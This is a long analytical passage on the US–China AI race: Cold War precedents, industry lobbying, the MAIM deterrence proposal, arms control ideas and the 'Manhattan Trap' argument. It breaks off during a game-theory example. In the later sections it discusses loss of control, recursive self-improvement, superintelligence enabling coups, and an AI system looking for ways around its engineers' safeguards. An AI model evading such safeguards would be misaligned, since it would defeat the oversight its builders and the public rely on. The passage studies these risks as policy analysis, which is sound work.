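In the introduction to its Action Plan, the Trump administration claims that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards", and in the next sentence it recalls that the United States won the space race. The space race is a poor precedent for this claim. The Outer Space Treaty, which still governs what states may do in space, dates from 1967, two years before the Moon landing, and the two superpowers negotiated it while each still hoped to win.

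Mobile networks are a more recent example and fit better. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the plan by analysts at the Center for a New American Security, Vivek Chilukuri recalls that Chinese companies such as Huawei often won network contracts by offering financing, equipment and support in one package. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* warns that cheap, openly available Chinese models could similarly draw countries towards Beijing and help it build a "techno-authoritarian" order. This risk is a good reason to sell useful products abroad quickly, but a weaker reason to hurry towards the most powerful system possible, since a country buying software for its hospitals may care more about the price.

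The Cold War gives least support to the claim that falling behind is permanent. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in four years, and the United States overtook the Soviet Union in missiles soon after Sputnik. In Rampell's story, the country that was behind caught up and won. People who think AI is different usually argue that the leader would keep pulling away because advanced AI could help build its successors. They disagree with others about whether this would happen fast enough to make a lead permanent.

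The argument also assumes that the winner can control what it builds. When Axios asked Kuiken about loss of control, he replied that most people would rather see the American government have AGI than the Chinese one, and that there were risks to confront along the way. He did not say whether either government could control it. His answer is reasonable if the two countries are riding separate tigers, but it overlooks the danger they share if they are riding the same one.

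### Three races that ended differently

Kuiken told Axios that the space race, the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project were all contracts with industry to accomplish an objective. That is a fair point about procurement, but it leaves out how differently these efforts ended, both from one another and from the nuclear build-up, which he did not mention.

The Manhattan Project was a single secret programme to build one product, and its race ended once the bomb worked, though it was hardly a race because Germany was nowhere near a bomb of its own. If building AGI is like this, a government should guard its researchers, hide their results and deny its rival the necessary materials. But AI companies today sell their systems to the public, and some give them away. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms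 race have not yet appeared in AI.

The space race took place in public, and from 1961 it had a clear finish line, a crewed Moon landing. The Soviet Union had already put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, so Kennedy chose a goal far enough away for the United States to reach it first. The Soviet Union lost prestige when the United States won, but it remained a superpower for two more decades.

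The nuclear build-up had no finish line. The United States had more warheads at first, and the Soviet Union had more later, but neither lead was decisive because each side could always build more weapons or better ones.

The Action Plan's introduction says the United States and its allies must win the AI race "just like we won the space race", and calls the plan a "roadmap to victory". Yet it names no achievement that would count as winning. Elsewhere the wording describes a position that the country has to hold indefinitely. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*, the executive order behind the plan was about the need to "sustain and enhance" American dominance. The plan calls for an "enduring global alliance" and for American AI as the world's "gold standard". Sacks has defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's, but that is a market share,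 which could be lost the following year.

So the administration compares AI to the race to the Moon, which had a finish line, but describes a race without one, like the nuclear build-up. The stakes it describes also seem to come from the nuclear arms race, because losing the race to the Moon would not have threatened anyone's security. Most of the actual measures are industrial and trade policy. Chilukuri points out that a government seeking "dominance" may also find it harder to persuade its allies to depend on its technology.

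The choice of comparison affects government policy on chips. If AGI is like a bomb that one side will get first, selling China the means to build it is absurd. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that such sales were "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). If the contest is over whose technology the world uses, some sales make sense, and Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on chips China develops itself. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, supported keeping export controls on the most advanced chips but wanted to spread American technology abroad.

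In 2025 the administration decided to let Nvidia resume selling certain chips to China, which displeased many national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). The administration planned to take 15 percent of the revenue. Both sides wanted America to win the race, so that goal could not settle the dispute.

### Who gains from the race story

Critics object that the race story spread because it was useful to companies that wanted government contracts and lighter regulation. Much of the evidence comes from Yi-Ling Liu's investigation, which draws on her forthcoming paper with the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Transformer editor Shakeel Hashim, and Coleman Snell.

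Some proponents of the race view have a financial interest in it. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The technology companies Palantir and Scale AI cited the Chinese threat when they urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won a $249 million deal in 2022. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after warning that China might win. The fund invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

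The evidence on regulation is more extensive. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting American innovation would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), his prepared notes described American technology companies as a "key asset for America" and stated that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds a similar theme of "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies are doing necessary work for the country's values and interests.

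In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website that Andreessen's firm paid for warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year a group with funding from Meta ran advertisements on the same theme and opposed separate state laws on AI. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

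Companies used the race story heavily, and Altman's 2017 claim looks especially weak, but this evidence doesn't show that they invented the rivalry. China's government published its 2017 plan without Silicon Valley's help, and Rice's reaction to it can be explained without lobbying. Companies' commercial motives also differed. Nvidia used the race to argue against export controls while Anthropic used it to argue for them, so industry influence in general cannot explain which policy a government chose.

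Liu acknowledges that some advocates are sincere. She also discloses that Transformer's main funder, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, supported two of the research organisations that appear to have shaped Biden's approach to China. Some of the influence she describes therefore came from people who were worried about catastrophic risks rather than seeking contracts.

The obvious reply is that people can profit from an argument and still be right. American missile makers stood to gain from alarm about Soviet weapons around 1960, when the supposed missile gap was imaginary, and again around 1980, when the Soviet build-up was real. Their interest was the same both times, so it didn't show whether the threat was real. Judging whether China is racing towards AGI likewise requires evidence about what China is doing.

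The objection is stronger against what companies ask for. Even if all four claims behind the case for speed were true, it would not follow that OpenAI needs looser copyright rules, or that the United States would lose its lead because of a safety test in California. Senator Ted Cruz has argued that beating China must take priority over regulation, but the two conflict only where a particular rule would slow the country down. Each request needs its own evidence, and mentioning China is a convenient way to avoid supplying it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

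Exaggerating a race can also help start one. Even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story becomes widely accepted, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

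## The view that Cold War deterrence and arms control can be copied

The United States and the Soviet Union lived with the nuclear arms race for four decades without fighting each other directly, and some writers think AI rivals should copy this part of the Cold War. They believe that hostile countries can live with a dangerous technology if they develop a doctrine, meaning a settled idea, known to both sides, of what each will do and will not tolerate. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) argues in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* that AI needs the kind of strategic doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War, and has neither.

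Some of these writers favor deterrence, which means discouraging an act by threatening consequences that outweigh its benefits. They want the United States and China to threaten each other's most ambitious AI projects. Ferguson and others want the two governments to negotiate limits instead.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had both urged the United States to move faster on AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Its best-known idea is a way to stop any country from winning the AI race outright. They named it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

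The argument starts from the fear that one country could gain a decisive advantage. If only one country had AI systems better than any human scientist, it could develop new weapons faster than others could respond, and might even find a way to neutralise their nuclear forces. Promises would not reassure its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence was for peaceful purposes only.

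They think the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. The first country to manage this might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. People would be supervising very little of the work, so the country might also lose control of the result, which would give even its allies reason to worry.

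A rival that sees this coming therefore threatens to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage could range from covert interference to physical attack, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider the threat realistic because today's leading AI projects are large, hard to hide and poorly protected. A government that believes the threat will expect to spend a fortune on a project its rivals will wreck, so a bid for dominance isn't worth making. It can also safely hold back, since it can wreck its rivals' projects in the same way.

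The proposal includes measures to prevent escalation. Governments would agree on an escalation ladder, a series of responses from mild to severe that gives the other side chances to back down. They would discuss their red lines, the acts that would trigger sabotage, and open their projects to some inspection. The economist Sebastien Laye, in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, adds that they would need to put AI facilities away from civilian areas.

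In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney find it unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. It seems to be both. MAIM's authors expect powerful countries to sabotage threatening AI projects whatever anyone advises, and they recommend the ladder, the talks and the inspections to make this less dangerous.

### How far it resembles mutual assured destruction

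Neither arrangement depends on trust, and both require each side to stay vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty left cities exposed, and Hendrycks and Khoja similarly want governments to avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that rivals could take for a drastic escalation. Rivals would see a fortified project as preparation for a bid to win, and it would alarm them much as Reagan's missile shield alarmed the Soviet Union.

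Whether to leave AI projects exposed to attack is debatable, as it was for cities during the Cold War. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists three ways to prevent an attack. One is to harden and conceal AI facilities, because a rival that expects to fail may not try. The others are to threaten retaliation and to offer the rival something that makes peace more attractive, such as transparency or shared technology.

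MAIM differs most from mutual assured destruction in its timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival has done it any harm. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The nearest Cold War equivalent would be an American attack on the Soviet bomb project before 1949, which Truman never ordered.

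A threat to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project is in one respect easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because successful sabotage gives the government that carries it out what it wanted. Retaliating after a nuclear attack gains a government nothing, since its own cities are already in ruins, and strategists worried for decades that an enemy might count on it not to retaliate.

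Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence work, including reliable retaliation and a way to tell who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage needs neither, because the damage to a project is the same whoever causes it. This is a fair answer about whether sabotage would work, but the victim would still have to decide whom to blame afterward, and might choose the wrong country.

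Hendrycks and Khoja also expect much less of MAIM than mutual assured destruction has achieved. They hope it will hold for some years, until governments can replace it with something easier to verify.

### Red lines that are hard to see

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does not object in principle to enforcing limits on AI with threats. In 2023 its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for a moratorium on advanced AI and wanted the participating countries to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) judges the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds it weakest on the three about red lines. These require that the forbidden result be impossible to reach without crossing the line, that others can understand the line, and that they can see when someone crosses it.

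A recursion is a poor red line by these standards. It comes late, perhaps just before the advantage that everyone fears. It may also come gradually, as AI systems take over a little more of the research with each new model, so no single step seems to justify an attack. A company can also approach the line without aiming for it, because training a model to program better will probably make it better at AI research too. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would have to work it out from a distance.

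American reconnaissance aircraft could photograph the missile sites in Cuba. The Modern War Institute at West Point recommends Cold War writing on deterrence to people who think about AI, but it lists the difficulty of observing thresholds in AI among the first limits of the nuclear comparison. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, where Hendrycks is editor-in-chief, makes the same criticism of MAIM in particular.

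He and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AI systems designing its own successors would plainly justify sabotage. David Abecassis, another critic, suggested that a recursion might be over in days or weeks, but they say most projections allow months or years, which is enough time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have hinted that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

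The grid example does not fully answer the objection. An attacker may be unsure how much damage would bring a nuclear response, but everyone would notice the blackout. A rival may not know whether a recursion has happened.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to persuade countries to accept them. MIRI points out that this is circular, because without inspections a government cannot tell when to carry out the threat. The government could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, but that would be closer to blackmail.

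MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering enough computing power to train the most capable models. Outsiders could monitor these activities far more easily, but countries would have to give up, or at least postpone, many of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines may prove necessary, so the two sides differ mainly over how much ordinary AI development to give up for a line that outsiders can monitor.

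### Sabotage that only delays

Even a clear red line deters nobody if crossing it is worth the punishment. MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down, since developers can restart from an earlier version and an attack is unlikely to reach all of their equipment. Its essay draws on two tabletop exercises, games in which people play governments. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. The writer had not seen sabotage stop AI development in any game, but admitted the sample was small.

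A government that wanted to threaten more than a delay would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI. MIRI considers this much more dangerous because the rival would then face something like an ordinary war. It sees one point in MAIM's favour, which is that leaders often dislike risk and might not gamble an enormous investment on a project that would probably fail.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that the threat might not deter even if it were believable. A government loses its AI programme whether it gives in or refuses and is attacked, so it may as well refuse. One of the three later wrote *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, in which he doubts that the threat is believable, because he thinks neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

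Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against a government that refuses to stop. That government would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and its refusal would reveal its intentions. It might also choose safer methods if the harshest threats applied to a recursion. They do not think any government would persist against such a response. Still, slowing and exposing a bid for dominance falls well short of preventing it, and a rival that is only delayed might eventually win.

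An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes a bleaker view of deterrence as a whole. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. Because a disaster would hurt everyone but only the winner would get the prize, each government might rush out an unfinished and unsafe system to be ahead.

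Joining a race can be rational even for a leader who takes the danger seriously. Suppose he is sure that his rival will race, and that the race carries a 30 percent chance of disaster for everybody (the numbers are invented). If he stays out, he faces that 30 percent chance of disaster and a 70 percent chance of defeat. If he joins as an equal, the chance of disaster is the same, but he has a 35 percent chance of victory and a 35 percent chance of defeat. He gains by joining, however terrible the disaster would be, because staying out does not make it less likely. Suppose instead that his joining raises the risk of disaster to 40 percent. He still cuts the chance of defeat from 70 percent to 30, and a leader who dreads defeat might accept the added risk of disaster.

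The Lowy article concludes that deterrence will not save anyone, but the deterrence it describes is building more chips and bigger models. MAIM would also let the leader stay out of the race and stop the rival through sabotage. If sabotage worked reliably, neither side would have much hope of winning by racing, so neither would have a reason to take the risk. If sabotage only delayed the rival, the leader would face the same choice as before.

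### The temptation to attack early

A government can check whether an alarm is real before doing anything irreversible under mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM, waiting for certainty may mean acting too late. The false alarm over the missile gap only led the United States to build missiles, while a similar mistake about superintelligence could lead a country to attack a project that posed no threat.

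MAIM therefore lacks strategic stability for AI projects, because a threatened country protects itself by striking first. Peace lasts only as long as nobody starts a project that seems to call for sabotage. A country that wants to win the race also has an obvious reason to sabotage its rivals, and the victim could not easily tell whether the attack was meant to preserve the balance or overturn it.

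Mueller adds that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, which may be wrong. James Fearon, also writing in the same volume, thinks that even very advanced AI would not let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or build a perfect defence against it. If he is right, there is much less reason for sabotage, but a leader who disagreed could still order an attack. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) treats MAIM as an example of hype about AI's effect on deterrence, which she finds especially common among people in the AI industry.

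Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the catastrophes an AI race could cause. They think it particularly plausible if the leading country cannot convincingly promise not to use its AI to dominate the others. They reject racing but regard carefully designed deterrence as a possible alternative, so they do not think every threat must lead to war.

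Hendrycks and Khoja believe that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself. In their view, poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would push countries towards early attacks with or without a doctrine. They expect that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this describes a bid for total dominance much better.

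They are probably right that the fear would exist anyway. But a doctrine also gives armed forces a reason to prepare attacks in peacetime and leaders a justification for ordering them. The ladder and the talks are supposed to offset this, so they would have to be in place before the first serious alarm. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them into it.

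### Ferguson's case for détente

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Ferguson (2026) also fears an early attack, but he wants to prevent it by agreement. The Cold War superpowers eased tensions in the 1970s, a period known as détente, and signed their first treaties limiting nuclear arsenals. Ferguson thinks the United States and China should reach détente much faster.

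Ferguson starts with Henry Kissinger's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, published in 1957, when the United States still relied on the threat of massive retaliation. Kissinger saw that an all-out nuclear war would be so ruinous that an enemy might not believe the threat of one. He proposed preparing for limited nuclear wars instead. Academic strategists never accepted this idea, but Ferguson says it became an essential part of NATO's plans for defending Europe. The United States later adopted "flexible response", which gave presidents options short of total war, and then turned to arms control.

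Ferguson wishes someone with Kissinger's gifts would write an equivalent of Kissinger's book about AI, and he gave his own paper the title he imagines for that book. He does not explain what the AI counterpart to limited nuclear war would be, and in his proposals he draws more on the arms control treaties than on Kissinger's book.

Ferguson finds two dangerous races in the late 1950s and early 1960s. One was a long struggle between Mafia families, in which the gangster Vito Genovese tried to have his rival Frank Costello killed in May 1957. The other was the superpower rivalry that led to the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Ferguson compares the Mafia families to about five American companies that are now fighting over a huge new market that no regulator controls. He wants these companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He insists that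 the Mafia comparison is less far-fetched than it looks, but his argument about China does not depend on it.

That case begins with the expectation that the United States will probably build the most powerful systems first. In the spring of 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that found serious flaws in widely used software, one of them 27 years old. Ferguson thinks the United States would have such models at least six months before China. Anthropic then called for policies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. He argues that it is rational for Beijing to fear a devastating American cyberattack. Reports about AI in the war with Iran have probably increased that fear, though he thinks they exaggerate AI's role.

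China might therefore act first. Ferguson expects it to try to take control of Taiwan's chip industry, which makes nearly all of the world's most sophisticated chips. China might not need to invade, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and dare the United States to resist. He calls this the "Taiwan Semiconductor Crisis" and believes it is much closer than most experts think.

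Ferguson compares the present to two moments in the Cold War that are hard to reconcile. When he explains why China might attack, he compares American models to the nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. When he warns of a crisis and recommends détente, he turns to 1962, long after the monopoly had ended. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) recall a 1962 American estimate that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful first strike by the United States. Mutual fear of that kind eventually made both governments willing to accept limits, and it did not exist in the 1940s.

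Ferguson concedes that the Soviet Union refused to discuss limits until it had caught up, but he argues that China needs to discuss them now because it is behind and exposed. However, a government that is behind may suspect that an agreement will keep it there. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when it had no bomb, and China today is staying out of nuclear disarmament talks. To accept an agreement on AI, China would probably need some American concession, such as looser controls on chips, and Anthropic wants those controls to be tighter.

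He also argues that the United States cannot afford an uncontrolled arms race. It has spent more on interest payments than on defence since 2024, and it could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz at an acceptable cost during the war with Iran. He wants Washington and Beijing to use their joint lead to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, as the nuclear powers did with the bomb in the late 1960s. But Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, so an agreement would have to come very quickly or apply to later models.

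Near the end of the paper, Ferguson asks whether people have built more nuclear warheads or power stations. There are more than 12,000 warheads and only 436 working reactors. The comparison is odd because one reactor can supply a city for decades, while a country may build thousands of warheads to threaten the same few hundred targets. Ferguson's point about timing is more persuasive. Physicists understood from the start that fission might produce both energy and bombs, and by his account the bomb arrived about six years before the first nuclear power station.

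An agreement or détente also needs a willing partner. The US 2026 National Defense Strategy held that a "decent peace" was possible on terms that China could accept. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) calls this claim baseless and insists that whether anyone can deter China ultimately depends on China.

### Kissinger and Allison on arms control

Kissinger made his own case for AI arms control in the last year of his life, in an article with the political scientist Graham Allison. They think the most useful discovery of the Cold War was that deadly enemies could share a few interests. The superpowers found some of these while still competing for advantage. They agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere to protect their own citizens from fallout. Each also wanted the other to keep its weapons away from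 terrorists, so they discussed how to do it.

Above all, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted more countries to have the bomb. Kissinger and Allison regarded the nonproliferation treaty of 1968 as perhaps the most important result. In 2023, they believed that the United States and China had a similar opportunity because only those two countries could train the most advanced models, and that it would not last.

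They reject more ambitious proposals to pause AI, abolish it or put it under a world authority. In their view, these proposals repeat ideas that failed in the nuclear age, because each would require leading countries to give up some of their sovereignty. They claim that no great power has ever forgone a new technology that a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Britain and France, for example, built their own nuclear weapons even though they had American protection.

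If this is right, the Cold War offers a precedent for limiting the most dangerous uses of AI but not for halting its development. Their proposals were accordingly modest. President Biden and Xi Jinping would discuss the risks in private and appoint a group of scientists to advise them. Formal negotiations would come later, followed eventually by an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

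Kissinger and Allison also name three differences between AI and nuclear weapons that make arms control harder. Private companies develop AI, and they are bound to give national interests too little weight. Inspectors can count warheads and missiles, but much of AI consists of ideas and software. Nuclear arms control took decades, and Kissinger and Allison think there is not that much time for AI.

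Kissinger had been more pessimistic in 2019. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019), he told an audience at MIT that with AI "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons", so rivals would be much less willing to share information. The later article does not resolve this difficulty, but it emphasizes informal talks, which suit the problem because the two sides can compare fears without revealing everything they have.

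Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explain that formal limits are awkward because civilian and military AI are often the same systems. Inspections strict enough to catch cheating would therefore also expose commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading governments and companies form a kind of cartel to set standards, such as distinctive hardware or digital watermarks, that make military AI recognisable. Companies would join to get government contracts and access to markets. Such standards might calm fears about weapons, but they would do much less about loss of control, which could just as easily begin in a civilian laboratory.

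*AI, arms control and the new cold war*, a response to Kissinger and Allison in The Strategist, proposes extending an existing agreement, the Australia Group, to cover AI tools that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The group's member countries coordinate their controls on materials for such weapons. The proposal is far narrower than a general treaty on AI, and the countries already know how to work together.

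### Which nuclear lessons transfer

Eoin McNamara's *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, examines the nuclear lessons one by one. He thinks critics and enthusiasts have both been too selective.

The first Cold War lesson he keeps is the value of experts who warn governments about dangers they understand. Nuclear scientists helped design safeguards, and he credits AI experts with helping persuade the Biden administration to move from voluntary guidelines to binding rules in October 2023. But nuclear scientists mostly worked for governments, while many AI experts have closer ties to companies that stand to make a lot of money.

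He also hopes for something like the nuclear taboo, the stigma that the nonproliferation treaty attached to countries that seek the bomb. That treaty took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into force. Stigma was never the only barrier, since nuclear weapons are hard to make, whereas many AI systems are easy to copy once somebody has paid for the original. McNamara would therefore also require licences for dangerous systems and track the chips companies use for training, much as governments track uranium.

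Choosing what to stigmatise would be harder still, because AI affects almost every part of society. He suggests starting with narrow military uses such as autonomous weapons and targeted killing, though he thought even that was unlikely at the time. Biden and Xi had met in November 2023 and agreed on little more than further talks.

McNamara expects more from two ideas he thinks people have neglected. The first is strategic stability, by which he means that the great powers would adopt the same safety principles and each would keep to them because the others did. The second is GRIT, Osgood's method of starting with one friendly step and waiting for a response. He proposes that the European Union go first, since it cares less about military advantage than the United States, China or Russia do and would benefit if the countries in the lead slowed down.

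The EU could take such a step at little risk, but it is hard to see why the United States or China would respond. When Kennedy suspended atmospheric tests in 1963, he stopped something the Soviet Union had reason to fear. American and Chinese leaders fear each other's AI, so European restraint would not make either feel safer.

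## The view that racing endangers both sides whoever leads

Advocates of speed fear that China will win the AI race, while advocates of deterrence are worried about anyone winning it. Other writers are more afraid of the technology itself. If an advanced AI system can harm the country that builds it, building it first does not make that country safe, and a rival's failure to control its own system is bad for everyone. Of the three views, this one is closest to the image of rivals riding the same tiger.

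### Danzig's warning to the American military

An early version of the argument, CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), did not depend on superintelligence. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, wrote it for American defence and intelligence officials, who wanted technological superiority over every potential enemy. He understood why they wanted it but warned that superiority was not the same as security. New technologies such as AI and synthetic biology are complex and opaque, and they interact in unfamiliar ways, so he expected accidents, sabotage and unplanned side effects. He predicted that the United States would several times lose control of what it had created.

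Deterrence, the usual argument for superiority, does not prevent accidents. Danzig thought pursuing a lead would probably cause more accidents, because other countries soon copy new technologies and may spend less on safety than the United States does. He saw little benefit in the usual remedy of keeping "humans in the loop", and doubted that anyone could reliably estimate the risks.

Danzig wanted the armed forces to prepare for accidents with some of the energy they devote to enemy attacks, and to design systems that fail less disastrously. He also wanted the United States to help its opponents control their own technology, since a pathogen or computer virus that escapes in one country can harm another.

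Danzig used "loss of control" to mean many kinds of accidents, including ones that people could eventually stop. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) also warned that countries that believed they were racing would rush to deploy unsafe AI and endanger themselves as much as their opponents, but it dismissed fears of a robot uprising. So a person can think that racing endangers both sides without believing that AI will ever escape human control.

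### Nuclear accidents and near misses

Nuclear weapons also endangered the countries that owned them. For years the American military counted no more than 32 "broken arrows", its term for accidental launches, detonations, thefts and losses of nuclear weapons. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser, a journalist who wrote a history of these accidents, claims that the official list contains errors and omits important events.

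The United States had many accidents while it kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air. Crews dropped bombs by mistake, planes crashed, and several of these incidents nearly caused nuclear explosions, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, though at least some of the safety systems worked each time. In 1966 the United States lost control of four hydrogen bombs over Palomares, Spain, and for a time could not find one of them. The flights ended in 1968, the day after a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, and contaminated the area. Moran (2009) thinks Americans tolerate nuclear weapons only because they believe their government controls them.

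In 1980 a missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, and killed one person. The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety* reviews Schlosser's account of the accident and concludes from it that the parts of a nuclear weapons system, including the people who run it, interact in ways that are hard to understand, especially when something unusual happens.

False alarms threatened both sides. In 1995 the Russians mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket on their radar for a missile from an American submarine. A war that began this way would have killed people in both countries, whichever had more warheads. Governments also accepted some of these dangers to gain an advantage. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe recall in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, even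 though he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a nuclear war.

This history supports Danzig's view that military superiority does not prevent accidents. It is a weaker guide to AI systems that pursue goals, because a bomb could go off by mistake but had no aims of its own. An AI system might look for a way around the safeguards engineers put on it, which a warhead cannot do.

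### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant two assumptions that supporters of a US race to superintelligence need, and argue that racing is self-defeating if both are true. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever built it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

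They begin with war and, like Hendrycks and Khoja, expect that rivals might attack such a project before it succeeded. China or Russia might even risk limited strikes on data centres and chip factories, hoping that the United States would not respond with all-out nuclear war.

The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals did not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have nobody to beat. It could try to hide the project, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could conceal such large data centres and so much electricity use. Its rivals might also hold off because they expected to win themselves, but they would then have to be close behind, leaving the United States no time to spare for safety. Better security against spies does not solve the problem either, because rivals who can no longer keep up by stealing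 the research have more reason to attack.

If the United States finishes the project anyway, losing control of the system would be a disaster, because a machine that can defeat a superpower's armed forces can also defeat its builder's. Katzke and Futerman add that the lead would probably be decisive only if the system's abilities improved very quickly, since rivals could match or disrupt gradual progress. Such rapid improvement would also leave developers the least time to work out how to control the system.

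Even if a superintelligence were obedient, the few officials or executives who controlled it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Advocates of an American project say it would protect liberal democracy from China, but Katzke and Futerman answer that a project run in haste and secrecy could end liberal democracy at home.

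The argument works well against anyone who is confident that superintelligence will be decisive but unworried about controlling it. However, Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, then later conclude that the probability is high. They show that a decisive superintelligence would be harder to control than a less powerful system, but not whether the chance of disaster would be 2 percent or 50 percent, which matters for their game theory.

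The online post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that people who say "if we don't build it, they will" are describing a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each country races whatever the other does. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the game in the 1950s. Abraham, Kavner and Moon apply it to AI in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

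Katzke and Futerman think the contest is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does but would race if the other races. Their illustration, read as their text requires, gives each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to cheat, so Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could survive with imperfect checks.

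### A worked example

A simple game shows when each description is right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each country gets 2 points from mutual restraint, 10 from winning, −10 from losing, and −100 from a catastrophe. If only one country races, a catastrophe occurs with probability q, and without a catastrophe the racer wins. If both race, a catastrophe occurs with probability p, and without one each country is equally likely to win.

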